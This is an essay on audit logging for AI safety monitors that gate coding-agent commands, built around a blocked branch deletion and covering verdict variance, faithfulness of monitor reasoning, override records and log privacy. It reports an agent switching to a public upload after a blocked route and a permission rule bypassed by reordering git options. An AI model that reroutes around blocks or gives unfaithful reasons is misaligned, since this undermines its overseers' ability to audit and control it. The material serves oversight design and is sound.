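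Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how batching affects a small model's choice of tokens. They recorded which token the model ranked highest at 32,640 points, first running each input alone and then in batches of 32. In a 16-bit number format common in deployment, batching changed 320 of the choices, or about 1%, while running the inputs alone a second time changed none. In a 32-bit format, batching changed none, but that format roughly doubles the memory and computation needed.

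Small differences build up in longer text, because each new token depends on the ones before it. If every token had an independent 1% chance of changing, a 100-token explanation would have about a 63% chance of at least one change, compared with 1% for a one-token verdict. In a test on school maths problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of a small model's answers differed in at least one place between batch sizes of 1 and 32. So a monitor's written reason will probably change more often than its verdict.

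The effect also depends on input length and hardware, which an investigator could easily overlook. One model's results did not vary with batch size on 512-token inputs, but did for some batch sizes on 384-token inputs. An engineer who tested only 512-token inputs would wrongly conclude that reruns always match. The same operations gave identical results in and out of a batch on Apple's graphics system, but not on the Nvidia chips.

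Almost all changes happen where two candidates are nearly tied, so rechecking only those steps may take less computation than running everything at high precision. *MarginGate* (2026) does this with a slower, repeatable calculation. On one model with 8 billion parameters, it made the output fully repeatable while rechecking 18.56% of the steps. A customer can benefit only if the company hosting the model has installed such a method.

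There is less evidence on whole verdicts. Yagubyan repeated each comparison 50 times at the default temperature, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it. Rounding and chance may explain only part of the variation, because Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, and one of the models tended to favour whichever came first.

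An investigator should therefore rerun the monitor several times and report the count, such as "blocked in 9 of 11 reruns". In Yagubyan's tests, the majority decision from 11 runs matched the majority decision from all 50 with an average probability of 95%. If one rerun allows the delete command, the case may have been borderline, but that result is not evidence that someone falsified the original block.

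### After the original model is retired

After a provider withdraws a model, an investigator can no longer run it, but can still read its recorded verdicts and recompute decisions from its recorded scores. Running the same input through the successor model shows how the current monitor would treat that input. Suppose the developer complains a year later about the blocked deletion, and the new model allows the command. That does not make the original block an error. A person can still judge the block from the recorded input and the policy in force at the time.

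An organisation that runs an open-weight model itself can archive the parameters and the serving software, though it may also need the same type of hardware to reproduce verdicts exactly. A customer of a hosted model usually cannot do this, so it should run any tests it is likely to need before the provider retires the model. Scoring a fixed set of inputs several times would show later investigators how much the model's verdicts varied and which kinds of content it scored around 0.83.

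### What a written reason can prove

Suppose the reason stored for the blocked deletion reads, "The user may have meant only her local branches." A reader can establish from the log that the monitor output those words, but not that this consideration caused the block.

A monitor's reason may contradict its verdict. *ConsisGuard* (2026) describes monitors that identify a harmful risk in their reasoning and then output "safe", or that block content for a reason that doesn't justify a block. The log should therefore save the verdict in its own field, and software should not infer it from the reason. A fluent reason can also mislead a reviewer. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) warns that an invented justification can make a wrong decision look well supported.

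Na found signs that some monitors settle on a verdict before they write the reason. When Na had a reasoning monitor rewrite its reasoning, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. In a later test of a monitor that also handles images, 2.5% of text verdicts and 7.8% of image verdicts changed. These figures are weak evidence by themselves, because several sound arguments can lead to the same correct verdict. Na also examined the text monitor's internal state as it wrote. A simple classifier could predict the final verdict from that state near the start of the reasoning, about as confidently as at the end.

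Auto mode's reasoning stage reverses most of the filter's false alarms, but it is not a clear counterexample because it also lacks the filter's instruction to err towards blocking. Anthropic's published results do not separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the instruction.

Irrelevant information can also shape the reasons a model gives. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five small open models to compare summaries labelled with the kind of system that had supposedly written them. In most tests the two summaries had essentially the same content. Changing the labels altered the explanations considerably, even where the verdict stayed the same. When the researchers first showed false labels and then revealed the true ones, the models changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases.

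That figure fell to between 5% and 22% when the models had to write notes with quoted evidence first and could not edit them afterwards. The study covered only summaries and gave no margins of error. The method would still suit a log well, because a reviewer can check a quotation against the monitor's input much more easily than they can check a claim about the monitor's motives.

If a model produces both a reasoning trace and a final explanation, the log should store them separately. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested whether models acknowledged hints that had influenced their answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hints in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and in none of its final answers. Across the study, the share of reasoning judged faithful was 69.7% under one scoring method and 82.6% under another. The trace or the explanation may repeat private details from the input, so both need the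 same protection as the input.

Some researchers think tests like these judge models too harshly. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It also points out that a model may repeat a hint only to reject it, so a mention doesn't prove the hint had any influence.

An investigator who needs to know what caused a verdict can change one fact in the input and run the monitor again. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cautions against treating a single run as definitive, so the original and changed inputs each need several runs. For the branch deletion, the investigator could replace the developer's vague request with "Delete these nine remote branches", followed by their names. Auto mode's rules let a specific instruction like this override most blocks. If the classifier then allows the command in nearly every run,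 the vagueness of the original request probably did cause the block. If it still blocks the command, the written reason was at best incomplete.

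## Recording what was done and who overrode it

A verdict of "block" is an instruction to other software, which may fail to carry it out. The program that runs the agent's commands could miss the instruction or receive it after the command has started. Engineers testing a new monitor may also have set the system to record verdicts without enforcing them. In each case, the verdict entry would read "block" even though the branches were gone.

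### From verdict to effect

An intervention should get a new log entry each time it reaches a new state. For the first delete command, U-481, the entries could look like this.

| State | Time | Event | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 14:02:14.300 | The monitor's software turns the verdict into a block | Monitor's software |
| Sent | 14:02:14.310 | It sends the block to the command runner | Monitor's software |
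| Enforced | 14:02:14.330 | The command runner drops the command before starting it | Command runner |
| Effect confirmed | 14:02:15.100 | A fresh list from the server still contains all nine branches | Command runner |

The monitor's software can record that it sent a block, but only the command runner can record whether the command started. If a branch had been missing from the fresh list of branches, the last recorded state would be "effect failed", and an investigator would look for another cause, such as a colleague deleting the branch at the same moment. Fetching the list requires an extra request to the server, so a designer may want to do it only for actions that nobody can undo.

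The log should also record what happened after a command was allowed. By default, Git treats each branch in a delete command separately. If the server protected two of the nine branches, it would refuse to delete those and delete the other seven, so the log needs a result for each branch. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's optional record of tool output covers only calls that return successfully, so a command that deleted seven branches and then reported an error could leave no output in that record.

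In hospital software, too, a choice may not have its intended effect. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert that recommended treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. When a doctor accepted the alert, the software placed the recommended orders in a basket, but the doctor still had to sign them. Doctors signed only 32.5% of the blood tests placed this way and none of the referrals to a kidney specialist. A log that recorded only acceptances would have greatly overstated how much care the alert produced.

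### Missing and late verdicts

When a check produces no verdict, a system "fails closed" if it refuses the action and "fails open" if it lets the action run. Anthropic's agents Claude Code and Cowork both fail closed, and Cowork's exported records give checks that produced no verdict the value "unavailable".

When a check times out, the log should record the error and which default the software applied. On the day when six of 300 checks timed out, the system refused six actions that the monitor never judged if it failed closed, or let them run unchecked if it failed open.

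An organisation's script can change a command after Anthropic's server has reviewed it, so that the verdict no longer fits the command. Claude Code may then deny the command, according to Anthropic's documentation of permission modes. An investigator would need both versions of the command to understand that denial. If the server does not review a session, Claude Code sends its own classifier requests instead, so the log should also identify which check produced the verdict.

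Refusing by default can also cause harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of hospital studies, mentions an alert that doctors could hardly bypass and that caused clinically important delays to treatment. The log should therefore show how long each refusal delayed the work.

A monitor that reads an agent's activity only at the end of a turn may decide to block a command that has already finished. The log should give that block the status "too late". The software can still pause the session or restore the branches, but these are different interventions and need their own entries. The command runner should record both when the command started and when the block arrived, so that the two times come from the same clock and the status is reliable.

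### Retries by another route

An agent can be blocked from one action and still reach the same result another way. In an incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked it. A log of denials would include only the attempted public upload and omit that the agent had first tried an acceptable destination and switched after a technical fault.

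Software can link such attempts by comparing what they would affect, such as the report or the nine branches. Comparing the wording of commands is less reliable. For example, a user can have Claude Code ask before it runs any command that begins with "git push", but according to Anthropic, this rule does not match a push that puts Git's option for choosing a folder before the word "push". Links that software infers may be wrong, so the log should mark them as inferred.

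People can also bypass a block. Auto mode has "hard deny" rules for actions that its classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside server. Anthropic tells users who need such an action to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. If a developer runs it in her own terminal, the agent's log will record the block but not the transfer, which will appear only in the receiving server's records.

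### Docker's and Microsoft's audit records

Docker and Microsoft have published the formats of their agent audit records. Docker's *Audit record reference* covers agents that run in its sandboxes, isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* covers Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems and can fix some of them.

| | Docker | Microsoft |
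|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Allow, deny, approval required, approved, rejected | A person's approval or rejection of a proposed action |
| Execution | Separate outcome records for network, file, tool and resource actions | A start and an end record for each tool call |
| Links | Common fields give the session and the target | A call number pairs start with end; a trace number groups one request |
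| Content | Metadata only, without parameter values | The tool's full input and output |
| Reason for a refusal | Included in every denial | No event type for an automatic refusal |

Docker's separation of decisions from outcomes suits a monitor. A denied command should have a decision record and no outcome record. However, an allowed command without an outcome record is ambiguous, because the command may never have run or the record may have gone missing. Docker's common fields also contain no number that links an outcome to the decision before it. If an agent contacts the same host twice in a minute, an auditor may have to match the records by time.

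Microsoft's start record shows that a call began even if its end record is missing. But none of the format's nine event types covers a monitor's refusal, so a blocked call might leave no trace. Docker's format would expose less than Microsoft's, because it would omit the nine branch names, which Microsoft's would store along with the list of authors and dates.

Neither format documents enough about overrides. Docker records that someone approved a request, but its common fields do not include how long the approval lasts or why the person gave it. Microsoft has an event for approvals but does not list the fields specific to it.

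### The fields of an override

The entry for the developer's decision to allow the deletion could contain the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | Developer, account D-12 |
| Authority | May permit retries in her own session; may delete branches on this server |
| What she was shown | The full delete command and the rule name "Git Destructive" |
| Choices offered | Allow a retry, or leave the command blocked |
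| Choice made | Allow a retry |
| Scope | This command, once |
| Reason | None given |
| Time taken | 18 seconds from display to choice |
| Outcome | Retry U-484 ran and deleted nine branches |

The record of authority needs two parts because the right to overrule a monitor and the right to perform the action can belong to different people. A contractor might be able to allow a retry in his own session even though his manager never authorised him to delete shared branches.

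Anthropic's agent software exports usage records in which a single field shows both who or what made a decision and its scope. The field distinguishes between a decision from the settings, a decision from a script, a permanent choice by the user, a temporary choice by the user, an abort and a rejection. An investigator could therefore tell a single approval from a standing one, but would still have to find out what was on the screen.

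The choices offered matter because one click can both approve an action and change how the software handles later ones. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a shell command, one of the answers can be "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and changes the mode for every later one. Approving a plan (the agent's written proposal for a task) also sets the mode for the work that follows. If the session started with the option to bypass permission checks, one of the approving answers turns off further prompts for the rest of the session. A log with only the word "approved" would omit the change of mode, which is the larger decision, so the software should write separate entries for the approval and the change.

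The time a person takes to decide can show that they didn't consider the decision carefully, but not that they did. Nobody can read nine branch names in half a second, and a person who takes ten minutes may have been away from the screen. Claude Code's traces already record the time a tool call spends waiting for permission separately from the time it spends running.

### Standing rules, mode changes and appeals

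A standing rule may apply hundreds of times without anyone thinking about it again. The log should record the rule's creation in one entry, with the same fields as any other override, and the entry for each command the rule allows should refer back to it. An investigator could then see, for instance, that the developer wrote a rule in June to permit test runs and that it had allowed 214 commands by October, including some she probably did not have in mind.

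Such rules are often very broad. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command, and that another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. It also found that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Unless a hard-deny rule applies, a user can also prevent a block in auto mode by giving a precise instruction, such as a message that lists all nine branches. When this happens, the log should link the verdict to that message, because the permission came from the user.

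A change of mode overrides the monitor for every action until the next change. Claude Code has an event for this. Elastic, which makes log-search software, lists the event with the old mode, the new mode and the trigger. The trigger is essential because software can also change the mode, and such a change doesn't show that the developer distrusted the monitor. For example, auto mode returns decisions to the user after repeated denials, and an administrator's new setting can take a running session out of auto mode.

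Appeals come later, sometimes from people who took no part in the session. Suppose Priya complains a week later that two of the deleted branches held unfinished work, and an administrator restores them. The administrator's decision should be recorded in a new entry that links to the developer's override, and the earlier entries should stay unedited. The new entry should also state which facts the administrator had that the developer lacked. Otherwise, a later reader may blame the developer for ignoring facts that emerged only after Priya complained.

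### How carefully people approve commands

In the same August report, Anthropic said that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex, but neither the high approval rate nor the comparison with plans is strong evidence for this. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, and a user who rejects a plan may just want a different design.

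Anthropic gathered more direct evidence in an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They also ran the auto mode classifier on the same commands. The results below are derived from Anthropic's published totals.

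| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Stopping a command whenever either of them objected would have caught 943, six more than the classifier alone. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed level.

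These figures have limits. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, and they knew someone was evaluating them. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people. The study therefore cannot show whether someone who caught one dangerous command would look harder for the next. Every planted command was dangerous, so the comparison does not measure how often either side would have stopped harmless work.

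Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the harm and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

The experiment also suggests that an approval in a log is weak evidence that a command was safe. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a command was dangerous, then learns that a person approved it. If people approve every harmless command and 86.4% of dangerous ones, as the testers did, the chance falls only to 8.8%. The developer's decision in the branch session may be somewhat better evidence, because she opened a list and chose the blocked command instead of answering a prompt that interrupted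 her.

The method gives another reason to log what the person was shown. The researchers changed only the displayed text, and the dangerous commands could never run. A log of only the commands that ran would show hundreds of people approving harmless ones.

### What overrides reveal about the monitor

People override monitors for many reasons. According to *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, clinicians may override a hospital alert because it is a duplicate, comes at a bad time or concerns a known exception, or because they have made a sound clinical decision, so an override does not necessarily mean inattention. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check a patient's home medication that appears if a doctor opens the form before the pharmacist has finished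 with it. A doctor who dismisses the reminder is responding to its bad timing, and the medication may still need checking.

Hospitals have studied overrides for decades. When a doctor orders a drug, software may warn of an allergy, a clash with another drug or an excessive dose, and the doctor can usually proceed anyway. Researchers can then judge the decision against the patient's medical record. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 such studies. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and the studies that assessed those decisions found between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. When only alerts about clashes between drugs were counted, the range was 0% to 95%. It is therefore almost impossible to tell from an override rate alone whether the alerts or the doctors were at fault.

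Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, graded the alert and the doctor's response separately in 382 cases from an emergency department in Seoul. They considered 7.3% of the alerts relevant to the patient and 92.4% of the responses appropriate. Doctors rightly overrode an irrelevant alert in 340 cases and wrongly overrode a relevant one in 15. The researchers chose alerts that doctors often overrode, so the system as a whole was probably better than these numbers suggest.

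Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, reached a very different result at two Saudi hospitals. In a sample of 307 overridden alerts, they judged 80% of the alerts and 79% of the overrides appropriate. Both the alert and the override must therefore have been appropriate in at least 183 cases.

That combination is possible because the study judged alerts by whether they followed their own rule, and overrides by the patient's situation. For example, a doctor whose patient needs nine milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, may have to order tablets of several strengths. The doctor is right to override the resulting alert, even though the software correctly detected the same drug more than once. The block in the branch session could be similar, since the monitor followed its rule about vague requests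 and irreversible deletions, but the developer may have known that colleagues no longer needed the branches. Before using overrides to label the monitor's errors, an evaluator has to decide whether "error" means breaking the rule or getting the case wrong.

Recorded reasons help less than a designer might hope. Doctors at the Saudi hospitals overrode 4.2 million alerts. In 37.7% of cases they selected no reason, and in another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which only restates that they overrode the alert. They typed a reason only 13,461 times, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

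A sensible reason for an override may not be true. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked 121 overrides in which the doctor had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, and found that the doctor had done so in only 43. In 80 cases the doctor chose "other" and wrote nothing, yet the medical notes contained a plausible reason for 70 of them. A log should let people skip the reason and should record what they did afterwards in a separate field.

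The design of the buttons can also distort the count. In the kidney study, doctors had to justify an override but could choose "remind me next visit" without explanation. They overrode 59.6% of alerts and deferred 14.6%, and Samal and colleagues suggest that some doctors may have deferred to avoid giving a reason. A log should record deferrals separately from overrides and acceptances.

Some overrides appear only after the alert has closed. The records in Seoul classed 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted because the doctor had dropped the order. Park and colleagues read the medical files, found that many doctors had reissued the order within 48 hours, and classed those cases as overrides. They counted 355 overrides in total, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were overrides. A coding agent's log could miss overrides in the same way if a developer accepts a block and repeats the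 command the next morning in a new session.

The overall override rate can also depend on a few people. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that 40 of 584 prescribers received almost half the kidney-related drug alerts and overrode 90.5% of them. The other prescribers overrode 70% of theirs on average. The overall rate could therefore fall just because one of those 40 went on leave.

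Even expert reviewers may disagree about whether an override was right. Researchers often measure agreement with the kappa statistic, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Park and colleagues' reviewers scored 0.47 on the alerts and 0.28 on the doctors' responses before they settled their differences by discussion, although several studies in the earlier review reported values above 0.79. The log should therefore record a reviewer's judgement as a separate entry, include the criteria and evidence behind it, and allow "undecided" as an answer.

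## Keeping private content out of the log

If an organisation kept everything about the branch session in one file, an engineer who opened it to find out why checks had slowed down would also read about Priya's departure and the two clients. To prevent this, a designer can save less of the session's text and store it separately from the facts about the check.

### Separating the record from the text

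The routine record has an entry for each unit, verdict, intervention and override. It holds identifiers, versions, labels and outcomes, and engineers and auditors can read it every day. Messages, commands, tool results and written reasons go into the more restricted content store. Each routine entry identifies its item in the content store by a random number such as T-90417, because a file name could reveal what the item is about. A capture rule determines which text the software saves.

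OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for the records that software keeps about its own operation, recommends a similar split. By default, software that follows the conventions should not record instructions, inputs or outputs. An organisation that needs the text in a live system, and has a lot of it or considers it sensitive, should store it elsewhere, where it can have separate access controls, and put only references in the ordinary trace. The April 2026 version still listed a common format for those references as future work.

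Under the conventions, software should also send text to the storage routine even if it doesn't keep the trace. The store could then contain text that no record refers to. An audit log can avoid this by keeping every routine entry and sampling only the content.

### When to save text

| Capture rule | What an investigator cannot learn |
|---|---|
| Save everything | Only what the software never recorded |
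| Save text after an intervention | What the monitor wrongly allowed |
| Save a small random sample | What happened in most individual disputes |
| Save nothing | Whether any particular verdict was right |

Suppose a monitor checks 30,000 commands over 100 days. Fifty are dangerous, and it blocks 30 and misses 20. It also wrongly blocks 0.4% of the harmless commands, the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode, which adds about 120 blocks.

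If the software saves text only after an intervention, it saves 150 cases and none of the 20 misses. The saved text gives users good evidence for an appeal, but about 120 of the cases expose the private text of people whose harmless commands triggered an intervention by mistake.

Sampling a random 1% of the allowed commands would add about 300 cases and have an 18% chance of including at least one miss. To raise that chance to 90%, the software would have to sample about 11%, or roughly 3,200 cases. Saving every intervention and 1% of the rest is a reasonable starting point, since it covers only 1.5% of all checks. The routine record should include each case's probability of being saved, so that evaluators can account for the sampling.

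A reviewer also needs the developer's earlier message, so the software has to hold recent text in a temporary buffer and move the relevant items to the content store after a block. A buffer that lasts several days would also help with late complaints. If the monitor had allowed the deletion, nobody would have known the text was needed until Priya complained a week later.

*PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that filters what an AI assistant sees on a shared screen. Its log saves no text. In one example, the screen shows a support ticket number and an API key, which is a password for software. The prototype removes the key before the assistant sees it, and the log records the action and a fingerprint of the content, but not the key. No planted secret appeared in the log in 11 invented test scenes. However, Negi and Beshane wrote both the scenes and the rules, so the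 result mainly shows that the software works as designed.

They left their earlier experiments on how models behaved out of their findings because they had saved only totals, without the exact prompts, replies or model versions. An investigator with a metadata-only log would have the same difficulty reviewing a disputed block.

### Metadata that identifies people

A record can omit all conversation text and still reveal a lot. Docker's audit records contain no prompts, but they include the user's email address, the machine's name and the target of each action, which can be a file path. A path that ends in "redundancies-march.xlsx" may be more sensitive than the conversation about it. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, which covers its Cowork agent, says events include only metadata by default. Even so, every event includes the user's email address and the folders the user selected.

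Tool arguments often contain private content. The delete command is an argument to the agent's shell tool, so the software should treat it as text, like the monitor's written reason.

Rule names can be sensitive too. If a chat monitor's entry contains only an account number, a time and the rule name "self-harm", a reader will still infer something about that person's health, even if the monitor was wrong. When the model refuses a request in Claude Code, the telemetry records whether the refusal had a category but omits the category itself, such as "cyber" or "bio", unless the organisation turns on detailed logging. If software hid only the most sensitive rule names, a blank field would reveal that one of those rules had been triggered, so it should hide either all rule names from general readers or none.

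Exact times let a reader match entries with other records. If an entry is stamped 14:02, a colleague with access to a shared calendar could rule out everyone who was in a meeting then. A few months of entries would also show who works at night.

Some systems store embeddings so that software can search for similar cases. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text, and similar texts produce similar lists. An embedding can reveal private text even though its numbers look meaningless. Anyone with the same model can calculate embeddings for guessed sentences and see which come closest to the stored one. A nearly correct guess produces a close match, so an attacker can improve it step by step. Embeddings therefore belong in the content store, if the organisation needs them at all.

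### What a hash hides

Replacing an identity number with its SHA-256 hash does not keep the number private. Nobody can reverse the function, but an attacker can hash every possible number until one matches. A nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, so a computer making a billion guesses a second can try them all in one second. A deliberately slow hash function that allowed 10,000 guesses a second would extend the search to about 28 hours, which would not deter anyone who wanted the number.

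Names are easier to guess than numbers. An attacker with a list of 500 possible clients and 200 common ways to write a branch name has 100,000 candidates, which the same computer can test in a ten-thousandth of a second. PerceptFence's fingerprints would be open to this attack if the software calculated them without a key. An API key is usually too long to guess, but guessing a ten-digit phone number would take at most ten seconds.

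Anthropic's Claude Code can export a SHA-256 fingerprint of an organisation's settings, so that an administrator can see which machines run the same policy. It leaves the fingerprint out by default, because someone could recover a short policy by hashing guesses until one matches.

A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so someone without the key cannot calculate the fingerprint of a guess and check it against the log. Equal inputs still produce equal fingerprints, which helps an investigator confirm that both delete commands named the same nine branches. But this also lets any reader see that one unnamed client's branch appears in 40 sessions. A reader who knows which client generates the most work can probably guess whose fingerprint is the most common.

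Changing the key every month limits this kind of matching, but investigators then need help from whoever holds the old keys to follow a branch from one month to the next.

A keyed hash gives no protection against someone who holds the key, who can test a billion identity numbers as quickly as with an unkeyed hash. A separate service can hold the key and compute hashes on request, so that people who read the log never have the key. The service also has to limit requests, since anyone who can submit unlimited values can test guesses without seeing the key.

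The fingerprint of the monitor's exact input also needs a key. Even if the input is long, someone who knows everything in it except a client's name has only a few hundred names to try.

### How much automated redaction misses

Redaction software replaces private values with placeholders such as "[EMAIL]". Some tools search for patterns, such as the fixed opening characters of an access key. Others use a language model to find names. The software should run before anything reaches the content store or its backups.

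Negi and Beshane compared PerceptFence with Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal data, and gitleaks, a scanner for passwords and access keys. They made 480 artificial screens of the kind a developer might share with a support assistant, including terminals and customer records. Text-recognition software extracted the text from the screens, and 968 of the planted secrets and personal details remained in it. The last column covers screen types that Negi and Beshane had not used while writing PerceptFence's rules.

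| Tool | Values removed, of 968 | Share missed | Share missed on new screen types |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptFence | 889 | 8.2% | 2.6% |
| Presidio | 562 | 41.9% | 54.1% |
| gitleaks | 173 | 82.1% | 91.0% |

The comparison is unfair to gitleaks, which ignores personal data by design. Despite its low overall figure, PerceptFence missed about half of people's names, compared with 27% for Presidio, so in the branch session it might leave in a name like "Priya".

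PerceptFence also missed 9 of 26 private encryption keys because the text-recognition software had changed hyphens into long dashes. A log that saves commands directly as text would avoid that error.

The scoring was lenient in counting a value as removed unless at least 70% of it survived in one piece. Six digits of a nine-digit number could remain, leaving an attacker only 1,000 possibilities to try. This probably made little difference to the results, since PerceptFence's overall score changed by less than one percentage point when Negi and Beshane varied the threshold between 50% and 90% in a separate test.

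That separate test used disguised values, such as numbers with spaces between the digits. On the 2,400 cases that both tools processed, PerceptFence removed 39.8% and Presidio removed 26.0%. PerceptFence removed none of the values in Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, while Presidio removed 17.6%. Ordinary software often stores passwords in Base64, so a tool can miss them even when nobody has tried to disguise them.

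All the test material was artificial and in English, and Negi and Beshane had built one of the tools. The miss rates on a real company's commands could be higher or lower. Even at a miss rate of 8.2%, a session containing ten private values has about a 57% chance of keeping at least one after redaction, if the errors are independent. Redaction can reduce the harm from a leak of the content store, but it can't make text safe enough for the routine record.

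Redaction can also remove what a reviewer needs. On the new screen types, PerceptFence removed about 24% of the useful terms. It deleted the name "payments-db" all 50 times and a server's address all 45 times, although a support engineer would probably have been asking about them. Deleting the nine branch names would likewise make the blocked command harder to review. Consistent placeholders preserve more information, since a reviewer can see that "[CLIENT-1]" appears in two branch names without learning who the client is. The log should mark each replacement and record the redactor's version. Otherwise, a reviewer may think the monitor saw "[CLIENT-1]".

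### One encryption key per session

When session 77 starts, the software can generate a random key and use it to encrypt all the text it saves from that session. It keeps the key in a separate store. To delete the text later, the organisation destroys the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including copies on backup disks that nobody could easily find or edit. A typical key takes 32 bytes, so the keys for a million sessions fill only 32 megabytes.

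If the whole store used one key, the organisation could delete its contents only all at once. A key for each session lets it delete a single session, but not one person's information within that session. If Priya asked the organisation to erase her name from session 77, destroying the key would also erase the developer's instruction, which is evidence about how Priya's work disappeared. A key for each item would solve this, but the organisation would need many more keys.

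An item that appears in several sessions needs its own key. Suppose 40 sessions used the same file of standing instructions, and the content store keeps one copy to save space. The software can encrypt the file with a separate key and encrypt a copy of that key with each session's key. If the organisation then destroys one session's key, the file stays readable through the other 39 sessions.

Destroying a key doesn't affect copies outside the encrypted store. The developer's machine may still hold the conversation. Claude Code deletes old local data, but according to Anthropic it does so only when someone starts the program, and it doesn't cover every folder. A reviewer may have pasted the command into a support ticket, and the company that hosts the monitor's model may keep its own copy of the input. Search indexes and embeddings calculated from the text also survive unless the software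 encrypted them with the same key.

A deleted key can remain in the key store's backups. If an administrator restores a backup that contains the key, the text becomes readable again. The organisation therefore has to remove the key from the backups too, or wait for them to expire, before it reports the text as deleted.

The routine record can remain after the key is gone. An auditor could still see that the monitor blocked U-481 under configuration C-19, and the hash chain linking the log's entries would still be intact, but nobody could reconsider whether the block was right.

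### The branch session, field by field

The software could treat the fields for the first delete command as follows.

| Field | Treatment | What the routine record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unit, session and position | Keep | U-481, session 77, position 4 |
| Configuration, verdict, stage results, delays | Keep | C-19, block, 0.4 s and 2.6 s |
| Matched rule | Keep | Git Destructive |
| Exact time | Generalise | 14:00 to 15:00 |
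| Time taken to approve | Generalise | 10 to 30 seconds |
| Delete command | Generalise | "Delete nine remote branches" |
| Developer's name and email address | Replace | D-12 |
| Project folder and server name | Replace | P-3 |
| Branch names | Replace | Nine keyed hashes |
| Monitor's exact input | Replace | One keyed hash |
| Developer's message | Encrypt | A reference number |
| Authors and dates of the nine branches | Encrypt | A reference number |
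| Commit numbers | Encrypt | A reference number |
| Monitor's written reason | Encrypt | R-481 |
| Other branches in the list | Drop | Nothing |
| Machine name | Drop | Nothing |
| Embedding of the message | Drop | Nothing |

Where the table generalises or replaces a value that an investigator might need, the software should keep the original in encrypted form. For example, position numbers and delays are enough to follow the session, but someone comparing it with the server's own records will need the exact time in milliseconds.

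The rule name can stay because "Git Destructive" describes a command. If the same log also covered a monitor with a "self-harm" rule, general readers should see no rule names. Anyone with access to the repository can look up a commit number and find the author, even though the number looks random.

Dropping the rest of the branch list protects colleagues whose work the agent never touched, but then nobody can later check the prompt-injection probe, which read the whole list. An organisation that wants to audit the probe has to encrypt the full list instead of dropping part of it.

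The record is still not anonymous. A colleague who remembers the clean-up could work out who D-12 is and then recognise her in all her other sessions. Giving each person a new code every month would limit this, but it would also make it harder for evaluators to notice that a few people account for most overrides.

### What existing tools save by default

Most agent tools with published documentation leave text out of their logs unless someone turns on text logging. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, Claude Code's telemetry records the length of prompts and replies but not their words, and it omits tool arguments. It also replaces the names of users' own agents with "custom", but it does record the names of skills (reusable sets of instructions) that users write, so a skill named after a client would reveal the client.

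Turning on prompt logging in Claude Code also turns on reply logging, unless the administrator sets the reply switch separately. Turning on tool details adds complete shell commands, which here would include all nine branch names. These switches control which types of text are logged, regardless of the monitor's verdict, so an organisation that wants text only after a block would have to filter the output or attach its own script to denied actions.

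OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes similar defaults for Codex as of June 2026. Codex doesn't export its event log until someone configures a destination, and it redacts prompts unless the user changes a setting. However, its tool-result events include a snippet of the tool's output. In the branch session, that snippet could contain colleagues' names from the list of authors.

GitLab's *Audit AI events* covers a feature that was still in beta in October 2026. GitLab stores events from agent sessions only if someone turns storage on, but that setting doesn't affect live streaming, so an organisation could leave storage off and still send the events to another system. Some automated jobs keep only metadata, such as status, timing, model and tool names. The events can still identify people, because when an agent acts through a service account, GitLab adds the name and username of the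 person who started the session.

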